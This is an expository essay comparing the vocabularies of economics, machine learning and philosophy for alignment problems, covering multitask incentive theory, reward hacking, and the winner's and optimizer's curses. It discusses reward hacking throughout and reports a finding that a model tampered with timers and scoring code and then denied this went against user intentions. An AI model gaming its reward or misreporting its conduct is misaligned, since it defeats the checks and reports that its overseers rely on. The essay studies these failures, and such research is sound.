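# Parallel Vocabularies for the Same Alignment Problems in Machine Learning, Economics and Philosophy

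## When different fields study the same problem under different names

The alignment problem is the problem of getting an artificial intelligence (AI) system to pursue what its designers or users want. Computer scientists took it up fairly recently, but economists have studied delegation for decades, including how an employer can get an employee to do the job the employer has in mind, and philosophers have argued for far longer about what is worth wanting. Some of this work overlaps closely, but each field uses its own vocabulary, so a result can be known in one field for years while researchers in another derive it again or go without it.

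Suppose a school district pays teachers according to their pupils' test scores. The district wants pupils to learn, but it can't observe learning directly, so it pays for scores, and teachers may find ways to raise scores without teaching anyone more. Oliver Braganza, who studies such failures, uses test scores as his example in a University of Bonn interview, *What do peacock's feathers have to do with test scores in education?* (2023). A similar problem arose when the AI company OpenAI trained a system on a boat-racing game and rewarded it with the points it earned, as Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) recount in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*. The system learned to score highly by spinning in circles around the targets that gave points, and it never finished the race.

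Test scores and game points are both *proxies*, measurable quantities that people use in place of the goal that matters. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people use it as a target. The economist Charles Goodhart had macroeconomic indicators in mind. Campbell's law, from about the same time, covers education and other social fields, and Braganza says he and his colleagues kept finding more versions.

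### Contracts, reward functions and reasons

An economist would call the district a *principal*, the party who delegates a task, and the teacher an *agent*, the party who carries it out. The basic object of study is the contract between them. Ideally, the district would write a complete contingent contract, which aligns the two parties' interests by fixing the teacher's pay for every action in every circumstance. Real contracts are incomplete. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give the example of an order for 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday at $200. It looks complete, but neither party means it to require payment for rotten peas, or delivery after a hurricane has wiped out the crop.

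Private information makes the problem worse. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) sets out the standard kinds. The district can't watch every lesson (hidden action, or moral hazard), and it can't fully judge a teacher's ability before hiring (hidden information, or adverse selection). Both sides can also see some things, such as a lazy lesson, that neither could prove in court (non-verifiability).

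Sometimes the principal can avoid these problems without losing anything. If the agent alone knows what a project will cost, but doesn't mind risk and has enough money, the principal can sell the agent the project for a lump sum. The agent then keeps whatever the project earns and has every incentive to choose well. A teacher can't buy a class and collect the pupils' future earnings, so the district relies on test scores instead. Economists use the multitask model of incentives to study what the teacher then neglects.

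A machine-learning researcher would start with the *reward function*, which gives the numerical score that a system is trained to increase. A *policy* is a rule giving the probability of each action in each situation. During training, the system acts, the reward function scores the result, and the learning algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring actions more likely, without any negotiation with the system.

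The district chooses a pay rule w(x), where x is the test score. The teacher chooses effort e to maximize E[u(w(x))] − c(e), the expected utility of the pay minus the cost of the effort. The AI designer chooses a reward function r, and training searches for the policy that maximizes E[Σ r(s, a)], the expected total reward over the situations s and actions a along the way. The designer cares about some other function r*, which nobody managed to write down. In both cases one side fixes a rule about something measurable, and an optimizer responds to it. But the teacher had u and c before the contract existed, while the boat has no prior preferences to compete with the r that the designer supplies.

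Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield go through economists' explanations for why contracts are incomplete and find a counterpart in AI for most of them. People who write reward functions, like people who draft contracts, fail to foresee every contingency. Engineers can't use a reward that known techniques can't train a system on, just as courts can't enforce a term they can't verify. In both settings, the parties may plan to revise later. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that misspecified rewards are routine and largely unavoidable, and that designers should plan for them.

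The parallel between economics and AI alignment is weaker where economists assume bargaining. AI systems don't negotiate their reward functions, and LaCroix stresses that they have no inherent values that could conflict with their principal's. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield still think a strategic analysis applies whenever the specified reward differs from the intended one, because the system and the human are then trying to maximize different rewards. That seems mathematically right, but it is a less natural description of the boat-racing agent, which had no model of its designers.

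A philosopher would ask what the score stands in for, and whether that is worth having. Perhaps schooling matters because it makes pupils' lives go better. If so, is a better life a matter of feeling good, getting what one wants, or having things such as knowledge that are good for people whether or not they enjoy or want them? This is a question about *well-being*, which is one candidate for what has *value*. Philosophers use the word *reason* for a consideration that counts in favor of doing something, so a teacher can have a reason to explain fractions properly even if no pay depends on it.

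Economists and machine-learning researchers mostly take the principal's goal as given and study how to achieve it. Philosophers question whether the principal wants the right thing and whether the principal is the right person to ask. On the second question, LaCroix points out that a system may serve its developer perfectly at the expense of the people it affects.

### One name for two things, two names for one thing

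Some words appear in all three fields with different meanings, which is arguably more dangerous than having no words in common. To most economists, a *policy* is something a government adopts, such as a tax, though those who work with dynamic programming also use "policy function" for what machine-learning researchers call a policy. In contract theory, an *agent* acts on behalf of someone else, the principal. In machine learning, an agent is anything that observes an environment and acts in it, so it may have no principal. Philosophers tend to reserve the word for beings that act intentionally, which excludes a thermostat.

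*Utility* is probably the most confusing of these terms. Classical utilitarians used it to mean happiness. Modern economists use it to mean a set of numbers that represents a ranking. If someone prefers tea to coffee, tea gets the higher number, but the number doesn't measure how much pleasure the tea gives. In AI research, utility is often just the quantity a designer has told the system to maximize.

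Psychologists call it the *jingle fallacy* when people take two different things to be the same because they share a name, and the *jangle fallacy* when people take one thing to be two because it has two names. Hanfstingl, Oberleiter and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting jingle and jangle fallacies by identifying consistencies and variabilities*, trace the jingle fallacy to Edward Thorndike's 1904 book on mental measurement. The jangle fallacy comes from Truman Kelley, who in 1927 gave "intelligence" and "achievement" as his example. *Escaping the Jingle-Jangle Jungle* gives more recent examples of both. Two measures are labelled "orderliness", but one includes statements such as "I do unexpected things" and may capture spontaneity instead, while the other includes statements such as "I can never find anything". "Grit" may be conscientiousness under a newer label.

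Correcting one fallacy tends to cause the other. Wulff and Mata (2025), in *Semantic embeddings reveal and address taxonomic incommensurability in psychological measurement*, used a language model to place 459 personality scales in a space where scales with similar content lie close together. If a broad cluster gets a single label, some of the scales in it will have little in common, but if the cluster is split, near-identical scales on either side of the border will get different labels. Wulff and Mata found no straightforward way to decide how close two scales must be to count as the same, and the number of fallacies they detected changed with the cutoff they chose.

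Psychologists have lately worried much more about jangle than about jingle. According to *Beyond redundancy*, this makes it easy to mistake real conceptual differences for needless duplication. Anyone who looks for one problem under different names in machine learning, economics and philosophy runs the same risk.

### How close a match

Matches between two versions of a problem can be graded as exact, partial or loose. Two versions match *exactly* if they are the same mathematics with different symbols, so every theorem about one also holds for the other. They match *partially* if they share a structure but rest on different assumptions. A theorem about one then carries over only if the assumptions used in its proof also hold for the other. For instance, selling the project to the agent works because the agent has money and wants more of it, which isn't true of the boat. A *loose* match is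 only a resemblance, which can suggest where to look but doesn't allow any result to transfer.

Researchers can notice that problems in different fields are alike before they have a shared mathematical model of them, as Braganza's own subject shows. He and his colleagues gathered cases from economics, education, ecology and AI. One is the peacock's tail, which on one theory began as a useful signal of fitness and grew until its disadvantages outweighed its advantages. Another is a bounty on rat tails in colonial Hanoi, after which people noticed tailless rats in the city, presumably left alive to breed. The group concluded that one fundamental principle is at work in all of the cases. Yet peacocks don't intend to cheat, as Braganza points out in the University of Bonn interview. In 2023 he still described unifying the fields' mathematical models as the next step.

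### Results found twice, and results not found

The sociologist Robert Merton gave the classic account of repeated discovery in *Singletons and multiples in scientific discovery* (1961), which treated independent discovery as the normal case. He hypothesized that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples" (quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*), so that discoveries made only once are the ones that need explaining. For example, many of Cavendish's findings remained unknown after his death until other people made them again. The idea of multiple discovery has itself been rediscovered repeatedly. *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (Merton, 1963) found that, for at least a century and a half, observers had noticed multiple discoveries and drawn much the same conclusion without developing it further.

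A *duplicated result* is a finding that someone derives again without knowing about the first derivation. To show that a result is duplicated, one needs evidence that the two findings match closely enough to support the same conclusion, and some sign that the later author didn't know the earlier work. A missing citation is weak evidence of that, since people don't cite everything they have read. An author's later admission is much better evidence.

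Merton argued that duplicating a discovery can be useful. Published findings often go unnoticed, and a second discovery gives them another chance to be noticed. Agreement between independent discoverers also tends to confirm a finding, although he conceded that people have independently arrived at errors too.

Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* describes Hill and Stein's study of protein structures. Research teams usually submit these structures to a shared data bank in confidence before they publish, so the records show who was working on what. More than one team had independently worked on the same discovery for 2.9% of proteins, close to an estimate from 1974. This figure covers only rival teams within one field, so it doesn't measure how often an economist and a computer scientist publish the same idea thirty years apart.

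A *missed result* is a finding available in one field that another field needed and didn't use. The best model for it is "undiscovered public knowledge," an idea Don Swanson of the University of Chicago introduced in 1986. Swanson and Smalheiser restated it ten years later in *Undiscovered Public Knowledge* (1996). Suppose one set of articles shows that A influences B, and another shows that B influences C. Anyone who read both could infer that A might influence C. But if neither set cites the other, and no third article cites them together, perhaps nobody has drawn the inference.

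Swanson's first case was fish oil and Raynaud's disease, a circulatory disorder triggered by cold. Research on fish oil had shown that one of its components can make blood less viscous. Separate research on Raynaud's disease had reported abnormally viscous blood in patients. Swanson inferred that fish oil might help them, a hypothesis nobody had published. Two years later medical researchers reported a controlled trial in 32 patients, and Swanson quoted their conclusion that the supplements "may improve tolerance to cold exposure". The trial was small, but it tested the inference, which a list of missing citations can't do. Nobody can find out whether someone had once made the connection in private, so Swanson and Smalheiser limited their claims to the printed record.

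Besides undrawn conclusions, Davies (1989), in *The Creation of New Knowledge by Information Retrieval and Classification*, lists hidden refutations as a form of undiscovered knowledge. A refutation is hidden when one literature contains evidence against a hypothesis that researchers elsewhere still hold. In alignment, hidden refutations may do more harm than undrawn conclusions, since engineers can't use a proof that some scheme can't work if they never come across it.

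Showing that one field missed another's result takes more than a gap in the citations. The result must also hold under the first field's assumptions, and knowing it must have been able to change what researchers there did. Otherwise the difference in wording is probably harmless. For example, control engineers minimize a cost where economists maximize a utility, and the two differ by a minus sign. Such differences do little harm as long as each field has the theorems it needs.

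### The vocabularies side by side

The years in the table mark early and well-known statements in each field, though older ones exist for several entries. The economists' date comes before the machine-learning date in every row, sometimes by decades. The dates alone are not evidence of duplication, because the later authors may well have read the earlier work.

| Problem | Economics | Machine learning | Philosophy |
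|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarding a measurable stand-in for the goal | Distorted incentives, Goodhart's law (1975) | Reward hacking, specification gaming (2016) | Value capture (2020) |
| Choosing the option with the highest estimate | Winner's curse (1971) | Overestimation bias (1993) | Optimizer's curse, borrowed from decision analysis (2006) |
| Predictions and rules that change behavior | Lucas critique (1976) | Performative prediction (2020) | Reflexive prediction (1963) |
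| Tampering with the measure itself | Falsified accounts, earnings management (1985) | Wireheading, reward tampering (2008) | Experience machine (1974) |
| Inferring goals from choices | Structural estimation, dynamic discrete choice (1987) | Inverse reinforcement learning (2000) | Radical interpretation (1973) |
| Separating wants from mistakes | Behavioral welfare economics (2009) | Learning from biased or inconsistent choices (2016) | Informed desires (1979) |
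| Delegating to an agent with hidden aims or abilities | Adverse selection (1970) | Deceptive alignment (2019) | No standard name |
| Combining many people's preferences | Social choice, Arrow's theorem (1951) | Training on human feedback (2017) | Reasonable pluralism (1993) |

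## Rewarding what can be measured: multitask incentives and reward hacking

People had described this problem several times before anyone modeled it. In 1956 the management scholar V. F. Ridgway collected cases in which performance measures had done harm. In one, according to a summary by the accounting professor James R. Martin, a public employment office judged its interviewers by how many interviews they held. The interviewers sped up, and very few applicants got jobs. In another, investigators at a law-enforcement agency had a quota of eight cases a month. Toward the end of the month they picked quick, easy cases and put off some urgent ones.

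Donald Campbell, a psychologist who worked on how to evaluate government programs, needed accurate official statistics. In *Reforms as experiments*, Campbell (1969) observed that most administrators prefer evaluations whose outcomes they can control. His law, stated in a 1976 essay reprinted as Campbell (2011), is that the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, the stronger the pressure to corrupt it and the more it distorts the process it is meant to monitor. In Texarkana, contractors paid for raising test scores taught pupils the answers to items on the final test. Where police departments were under pressure to solve more crimes, a burglar could get a lighter sentence by confessing to more unsolved burglaries, probably including some he hadn't committed. Soviet nail factories made the largest nails when planners measured output by weight and the smallest when they measured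 it by number.

Two more versions appeared in 1975. Steven Kerr's *On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B*, written for management scholars, gives as one example universities that hope for good teaching but reward research. Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, observed that statistical relationships tended to collapse once the authorities tried to use them for control. The popular wording about measures and targets is a later paraphrase by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) argue that the term "Goodhart's law" covers several distinct failures. *Reward hacking* became a standard term in AI after *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016), and *specification gaming* followed about two years later.

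Some of these discoveries were connected. Campbell cites Ridgway's paper, and both tell the story of the employment office. *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020) credits Campbell and Goodhart with noticing the problem independently, but they noticed different parts of it. Campbell was interested in how people exploit a metric, and Goodhart in why inferences about a system fail when the rules change.

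The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's term *value capture* (2020) also covers a change in what a person values. For example, someone takes up walking for her health, buys a step counter, and after a while cares about the steps, though nobody pays her for them. Management researchers use *surrogation* for a similar confusion of a measure with the goal behind it. Government Executive's *When Performance Goals Backfire* (2019) reports two researchers' warning that a metric can cause some of this confusion just by being present, even when no pay depends on it.

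### When a fixed wage beats a bonus

Ridgway and Campbell could show that an incentive was doing harm, but they had no way to calculate how strong it should have been. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) provided a method in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*. They began by asking why employment contracts very often pay a fixed wage, when standard theory recommended performance pay wherever employers had good measures of output. They suspected that the theory went wrong by assuming the worker had only one task.

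One of their examples was the controversy over paying teachers by test scores. Suppose a teacher divides effort between basic skills, t₁, and higher-order thinking, t₂, at a personal cost C(t₁, t₂). The school gets a benefit B(t₁, t₂) but has only a noisy measure of the first task, x = t₁ + noise. It pays a fixed sum plus αx, where α is the bonus rate. The teacher chooses whichever t₁ and t₂ are personally best. The school anticipates this choice and sets α to maximize the total benefit to both sides minus the costs of effort and risk.

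If the teacher doesn't mind risk, the best bonus rate is

α = B₁ − dB₂.

B₁ and B₂ are the benefits of slightly more effort on each task, and d is the amount of effort on higher-order thinking that the teacher gives up for each extra unit of effort on basic skills. If B₁ and B₂ are both 1 and d is 0, the best bonus rate is 1. If d is one half, the rate falls to one half, and if d is 1, the school should pay no bonus. Noise and risk aversion lower the rate further. When the two kinds of teaching help each other, d is negative and the bonus should be larger. This all assumes that teachers would teach some higher-order thinking without extra pay for it.

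Holmstrom and Milgrom also proved that a fixed wage can be best even if the agent doesn't mind risk. Suppose a homeowner hires a contractor and can measure whether the work finishes on time, but not courtesy or attention to detail. The contractor's tiredness depends only on total hours, and the contractor will happily work a certain number of hours for a flat fee. A bonus for punctuality would lead the contractor to put all their effort into finishing on time, and without any attention to detail the job is worthless.

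With a flat fee, the contractor doesn't care how those hours are split between the two tasks, and so will follow the homeowner's instructions. If the homeowner adds even a tiny bonus for punctuality, an hour spent on punctuality pays more than an hour spent on detail, so the contractor spends every hour on punctuality and the job is worth nothing. A tiny bonus has this effect because the contractor finds the two kinds of work equally tiring and can swap them freely. The teacher's tasks need not be perfect substitutes, so a small bonus may shift only some of the teacher's effort.

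This would explain why home-remodeling contracts rarely reward timely completion, while contracts for more standardized commercial construction commonly do. Holmstrom and Milgrom also cite research on electronics firms, which found that difficulty measuring individual sales best predicted that a firm would employ its own sales force instead of independent representatives. In fast food, franchisees paid royalties of at most 10% of sales, while managers of otherwise similar company-owned stores typically had no explicit incentives. These patterns fit the theory, but firms chose their own contracts, so something else may explain both the contracts and the measurement problems.

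George Baker developed a related model at about the same time, published as *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement* (1992). His agent can distort effort even without risk aversion, because the performance measure responds to the wrong actions. Baker's *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (2002) distinguishes how noisy a measure is from how far it diverges from what the employer values.

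In a simple version, let a be a list of efforts, v·a their value to the employer, and m·a plus noise the performance measure. If effort costs half its squared length, the best bonus rate is v·m / (|m|² + ρσ²), where ρ is risk aversion and σ² is the variance of the noise. More precise measurement reduces σ² but doesn't change the angle θ between v and m. Even with no noise, the best bonus achieves only a fraction cos²θ of the possible surplus. If two tasks are equally valuable and the employer measures only one, θ is 45 degrees and the best bonus achieves at most half of the possible surplus.

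### The versions in machine learning

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), find the same neglect of unmeasured goals in a model without wages, risk or tiredness. A person values several attributes of the world, but a robot's reward includes only some of them. Resources are limited, so past a certain point the robot can increase one attribute only by reducing another. If the robot settles on a final state, every attribute left out of its reward ends up at its minimum.

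The harm depends on how low the omitted attributes can fall. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the person can end up arbitrarily worse off if at least one of them can fall far enough. The proof also assumes, roughly, that pushing the world too far in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. One example is a recommendation system whose designer cares equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being. The squares of the four values can sum to at most 100. The best total is 20, with 5 of each. Maximizing only the first two and letting the others fall to zero gives 14.1. In their simulation, overall utility rises at first, levels off and then falls. The 1991 model doesn't include this change over time because its agent makes a single choice.

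In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), Skalse and colleagues give a more general account. They call a proxy *unhackable* if no change of policy can raise the proxy reward while lowering the true one. When a system can choose any policy, including random mixtures of actions, this almost never holds, because the two rewards must rank all policies identically unless one of them is constant. The theorem is only about rankings, so it doesn't establish whether the hackable cases are serious.

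Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the 1991 model to AI and say openly that this is what they are doing. Their AI system divides a limited amount of effort among N qualities of its output, of which the evaluation covers K. The designer values quality i with weight wᵢ, and the evaluation rewards each covered quality with weight rᵢ. The system behaves as if it maximized total quality using these *effective weights*:

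- λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ for a covered quality
- (1 − λ)wᵢ for an uncovered quality

The number λ, between 0 and 1, measures how much the evaluation drives the system's behavior. The remainder, 1 − λ, reflects how far the system has absorbed the designer's own goals. A quality's *distortion index* is its effective weight divided by its true weight. Every uncovered quality has an index of 1 − λ, the lowest of all, and Wang and Huang prove that such qualities get too little effort. They point out that engineers can often calculate the rᵢ from a reward model before deployment, whereas an employer usually can't see how a worker's performance measure responds to each kind of effort.

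Suppose there are two equally valued qualities, each equal to the square root of the effort spent on it, and one unit of effort in total. The best split is 0.5 and 0.5, worth 2√0.5, or about 1.41. Now let the evaluation cover only the first quality, with r = 1 and λ = 0.8. The effective weights are 1 and 0.2. The system shifts effort until a little more of it would bring the same weighted return in either place, which makes effort proportional to the square of the weight. It spends 0.96 on the first quality and 0.04 on the second, and the output is worth 1.18, a loss of 17%. Other values of λ give quite different losses:

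| λ | Effective weights | Effort | True value | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 and 1 | 0.50 and 0.50 | 1.41 | none |
| 0.2 | 1 and 0.8 | 0.61 and 0.39 | 1.41 | 0.6% |
| 0.5 | 1 and 0.5 | 0.80 and 0.20 | 1.34 | 5% |
| 0.8 | 1 and 0.2 | 0.96 and 0.04 | 1.18 | 17% |
| 1 | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 | 1.00 | 29% |

### How much the assumptions settle in advance

Wang and Huang call reward hacking "a structural equilibrium, not a correctable bug" and say no alignment researcher should want to deny their axioms. But the formula for the effective weights already gives qualities the evaluation doesn't cover a smaller share of the total weight than the designer would. Since the system has limited effort to spend, those qualities must get less of it than the designer would want. Assuming that a system partly follows an evaluation with gaps is therefore very close to assuming the result. The size of the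 loss remains open, and at λ = 0.2 the loss is hardly worth fixing.

The axiom that evaluation is finite does not by itself imply distortion. It requires only that the evaluation have fewer dimensions than the output. An evaluation that reported exactly the designer's objective, the weighted sum of all the qualities, would be a single number, so it would satisfy the axiom and cause no distortion. Wang and Huang reply to a similar objection that a single score lets the system optimize in only one direction. That is true, but it could be the direction the designer wants. Distortion arises when a score omits or misweights a quality. Real reward models probably all do this, but that is an empirical claim, and counting dimensions can't establish it.

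One of their corollaries, that a covered quality with an index below 1 gets too little effort, is also false as stated. If r falls from 1 to 0.9 in the example above, the first quality's index falls to 0.92. That quality still gets 0.95 of the effort, far more than the ideal 0.5, because the division of effort depends only on the ratio between the weights.

Wang and Huang's most worrying claim is that reward hacking gets worse without bound as AI agents gain tools. Any two tools may interact, so the number of qualities worth checking grows roughly with the square of the number of tools, while evaluation budgets grow more slowly. For instance, suppose each tool and each pair of tools adds one quality to check, and engineers can check five qualities per tool. They can then check 50 of 55 qualities with ten tools, but only 500 of 5,050 with a hundred.

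Their own model doesn't support this. If all qualities remain equally valuable, with effective weights of 1 if covered and 0.2 if not, the loss is 17% when the evaluation covers half of them. The loss peaks at about 25% when a sixth are covered, then falls to 7% when only one in a hundred is, because nearly all the qualities are then uncovered and the system divides its effort among those in the right proportions. With no evaluation, the model predicts perfect behavior, which is believable only for a system that already has good goals. If the system has none, like the boat-racing agent, λ is 1 and the loss approaches 100% as coverage shrinks.

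Current systems do hack their rewards. In June 2025 the evaluation organization METR reported that OpenAI's o3 model had done so in 0.7% of runs on one set of mostly software tasks and in 30% of runs on a set of AI research tasks. METR thought the rate was probably higher on the research tasks because the model could see the whole scoring function. o3 answered no all ten times METR asked it whether this kind of behavior matched the user's intentions. But these figures don't test the distortion index, since some of the hacks interfered with the timer or the scoring code rather than neglecting an unmeasured quality. Wang and Huang leave controlled experiments to future work.

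### Weaker incentives for machines

The economists' remedy was to weaken the incentive, and developers of language models already do something similar. They usually train a model to maximize

E[r] − β · KL,

where r is the reward and KL, the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, measures how far the model's outputs have drifted from those of a base model. The best policy stays the same if everything is divided by β, which gives E[r]/β − KL. A worker who doesn't mind risk maximizes α times the measure, minus the cost of effort. So 1/β takes the place of the bonus rate, and drift takes the place of effort cost. This part of the match is exact.

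Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, call 1/β the reward strength and show that when it is too low, a model can keep favoring answers its user doesn't prefer. Suppose a base model gives a left-leaning answer to a political question 90% of the time and a neutral answer 10% of the time, and the user values the neutral answer at 2 and the other at 1. With a reward strength of 1 and the user's true values as the reward, the neutral answer's share rises only to 23%. Exaggerating the rewards to 3 for the neutral answer and 0 for the other raises that share to 69%. Too much exaggeration can lead to reward hacking and incoherent text, so Wang and colleagues cap the reward. They prove that the best capped reward gives the maximum to every response above a certain threshold and zero to those below it.

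Some optimization is worthwhile if the base model's better answers also tend to score higher. This is because a slight increase in reward strength, starting from the base model, changes the true value of the outputs at a rate equal to the covariance between reward and true value. In Baker's bonus formula, the best rate is likewise positive whenever v·m is positive. The contractor's best bonus is zero because even the smallest bonus redirects every hour, whereas the drift penalty makes a language model change gradually.

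A *quantilizer*, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, limits optimization more bluntly. It picks at random from the top-scoring options that a trusted base policy would produce, for example the top 10%. The expected harm is then at most ten times what the base policy would cause, no matter what the score leaves out. Holmstrom and Milgrom did not need such a guarantee, because their principal knows the value of every task and the agent's costs, and lacks only a good measure of what the agent did.

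Employers can also restrict what workers may do. Holmstrom and Milgrom found that firms should limit employees' personal business most strictly when their work is hard to measure. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider a similar restriction on a robot, which must leave unchanged every attribute that its reward doesn't mention. If the reward values the mentioned attributes as the person does, any increase in reward is a real gain. They acknowledge that it is difficult to protect many attributes that nobody has listed.

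Removing a bonus may not stop people from focusing on what is measured. Psych Safety's *Dysfunctional Consequences of Performance Measurements* says Ridgway is most often quoted for the claim that even measures introduced purely for information tend to define which parts of a job matter. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, a worker would ignore a measure that doesn't affect pay. An AI system should be more like that worker than a person is, because a metric that isn't used in training can't shape the system directly. It could still shape the system indirectly if developers used it to decide which version to release.

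### A partial match

The multitask model partly matches reward hacking. In both, effort moves toward whatever the evaluation covers, and the link between bonus rates and drift penalties is exact. The fixed-wage theorem assumes an agent who would do some of the work unpaid and follow instructions about which part, so it applies only to AI systems that already have roughly the right goals. Value capture matches the 1991 model only loosely, because Holmstrom and Milgrom hold the worker's preferences constant.

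The meaning of "reward hacking" has also shifted. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe a usage in which it means exploiting a loophole in the reward, and harm to something the designers left out is called a *negative side effect*. Wang and Huang use "reward hacking" mainly for neglect of what the evaluation omits. A method that reduces one of these problems may have no effect on the other.

The evidence that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem duplicates Holmstrom and Milgrom's result is weak. Hadfield-Menell had co-written *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* two years earlier, and the 2020 paper cites it. The theorem's unbounded losses are also new, because the worst Holmstrom and Milgrom's worker can do is neglect a task completely. Wang and Huang cite the economists but not Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper, the closest earlier work in their own field.

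The drift penalty is a better candidate for duplication. Developers introduced it to keep a model's language fluent, apparently without thinking of it as a weaker bonus. Wang and colleagues describe their model as related to contract design but don't explicitly use tools from that literature.

Research on reward hacking may have missed the economists' theory of job design. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that an employer with two workers should give one the tasks that are easiest to measure, with strong incentives, and give the other the rest, with weaker ones. In AI, that might mean training one model hard on whatever automated tests can check and another more gently on everything else. Wang and Huang don't consider this, and they leave systems with several agents to future work. The idea would be most useful where the two kinds of work separate cleanly, which they don't in coding, because the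 same model has to make the code both correct and readable.

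## Picking the highest score: the winner's curse, the optimizer's curse and overestimated rewards

A proxy can mislead people even if it leaves nothing out and nobody tries to game it. Suppose a company's analysts estimate what each of ten projects would earn, and they are as likely to guess too high as too low. The company funds the project with the highest estimate. That project is probably better than most, but its estimate is probably also too high, since projects that the analysts underestimate rarely rank first. On average, the chosen project will earn less than the analysts predicted.

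Suppose each project has a true value V and an estimate S = V + error, where all true values and errors are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. Half the variance in the estimates then comes from error, so a project with estimate S is worth S/2 on average. The highest of ten estimates averages 2.18, and the project it belongs to is worth 1.09 on average. With a hundred projects, these averages rise to 3.55 and 1.77. Choosing from more projects therefore yields a better one on average, but the average disappointment, the amount by which the estimate exceeds the true value, also grows from 1.09 to 1.77.

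The disappointment is larger when the options are more alike. If every project is worth the same, the highest estimate differs from the others only by its error. If one project is far better than the rest, it will usually have the highest estimate despite the errors, and that estimate will be about right.

### From oil leases to Q-learning

Atlantic Refining ran into this problem in the early 1960s, when it won nearly everything it bid on at a sale of drilling leases in the Gulf of Mexico and realized that it had overbid. Ed Capen, who later worked on the problem there, told AAPG Explorer, a magazine for petroleum geologists, that management asked its researchers for a solution. Meanwhile, the geologists and geophysicists lowered their own estimates, unaware of each other's efforts. The combined reductions made the bids so low that the company bought nothing.

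Capen, Clapp and Campbell published their explanation in 1971 and called it the *winner's curse*. A tract is worth roughly the same to every company, so the company whose experts most overestimate the oil tends to win. This is an extreme case of selecting for error, because every company is estimating the same true value. *On Competitive Bidding*, published in 1975, confirmed their hypothesis in a formal model and showed that it held much more generally.

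*The Winner's Curse* (Thaler, 1988) distinguishes two versions of the curse. The winner may lose money, or may make money but less than they expected. In one experiment it describes, MBA students bid for jars of coins and other objects, each worth $8. Their guesses averaged $5.13, but the winning bids averaged $10.01. In another, groups of three to five bidders usually made a profit, but groups of six or seven lost money. The larger groups bid more aggressively, even though having more rivals should have made them more cautious.

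The evidence from real oil leases was less clear. One analysis of 1,223 Gulf leases found an average loss of about $192,000 per lease. A second analysis, with different assumptions about prices and interest rates, found that the companies had made money. Even so, 12 of the 18 main bidders would have made more by bidding less, and the median bidder should have cut its bids by about a third. In a book extract published by Fortune (2025), Thaler and Alex Imas count the winner's curse among the early laboratory anomalies that also appeared when experts made high-stakes decisions.

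The same thing happens without an auction. In 1974 Keith Brown pointed out that the investment projects a firm selects tend to earn less than projected, even if its projections are right on average for all the projects it considers. Harrison and March called this *postdecision surprise* in 1984. Thaler applied their idea to hiring. The more candidates a department interviews, the better the person it hires, and the more likely that person is to fall short of expectations.

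In machine learning, the problem appeared in *Q-learning*, a method by which a system learns the value of its actions. The system keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total future reward from taking action a in situation s. After each step it moves that estimate toward

r + γ · max Q(s′, a′),

which is the reward it just received plus the highest estimate for any action in the next situation s′, discounted by γ. Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, showed that taking the maximum favors overestimates. If n actions are equally good and the errors are spread evenly between −ε and ε, the target is too high by γε(n − 1)/(n + 1) on average.

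Unlike an oil company, the system then uses the inflated number to estimate the value of earlier situations, so the errors can build up. In Thrun and Schwartz's simulated robot task, the largest possible reward was 1, but in one of the less successful setups the learned values were often too high by 10 or more.

*Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, 2010) tested Q-learning on roulette. The system could walk away or place any of 170 bets, nearly all of which lose about five cents per dollar on average. After 100,000 rounds of updates under one standard learning schedule, Q-learning valued every bet at more than $22.

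### Who had read whom

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The optimizer's curse*, gave the general problem its best-known name and argued that decision analysts didn't appreciate it well enough. Reinforcement-learning researchers more often call it *maximization bias*, according to *Double Q-learning for Value-based Deep Reinforcement Learning, Revisited* (2025). The reference lists show which of the earlier versions each group cited:

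| Work | Earlier versions cited | Earlier versions not cited |
|---|---|---|
| Thaler, 1988 | Capen, Clapp and Campbell; Brown; Harrison and March | |
| Thrun and Schwartz, 1993 | None | All of the above |
| Smith and Winkler, 2006 | Capen, Clapp and Campbell; Brown; Harrison and March; Thaler | Thrun and Schwartz |
| van Hasselt, 2010 | Capen, Clapp and Campbell; Thaler; Smith and Winkler | Brown; Harrison and March; Thrun and Schwartz |

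Economists and decision analysts were clearly reading one another. *The Optimizer's Curse* cites the oil engineers, Brown, and Harrison and March, so it extended a known result. Thrun and Schwartz probably worked out the bias independently. They derived it from scratch to explain failures in their own experiments, and all 20 of their references are to work on AI and machine learning.

Van Hasselt wrote that previous work had overlooked the problem in Q-learning, although Thrun and Schwartz had described it in the same algorithm 17 years earlier. His references suggest that he knew the economics literature on oil auctions better than the research on this problem in his own field.

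The best-documented duplication is between statistics and decision analysis. In 2007, a year after Smith and Winkler's paper came out, the statistician Andrew Gelman published a paper with Erwann Rogard and Hao Lu on the same bias in decision trees. Both groups used hierarchical Bayesian methods. In a blog post called *The optimizer's curse* (2026), Gelman confirms that the two groups worked independently and says that together they could have written something better. His paper, "Evaluation of multilevel decision trees", has had three citations in almost 20 years, and he blames its obscurity partly on the title.

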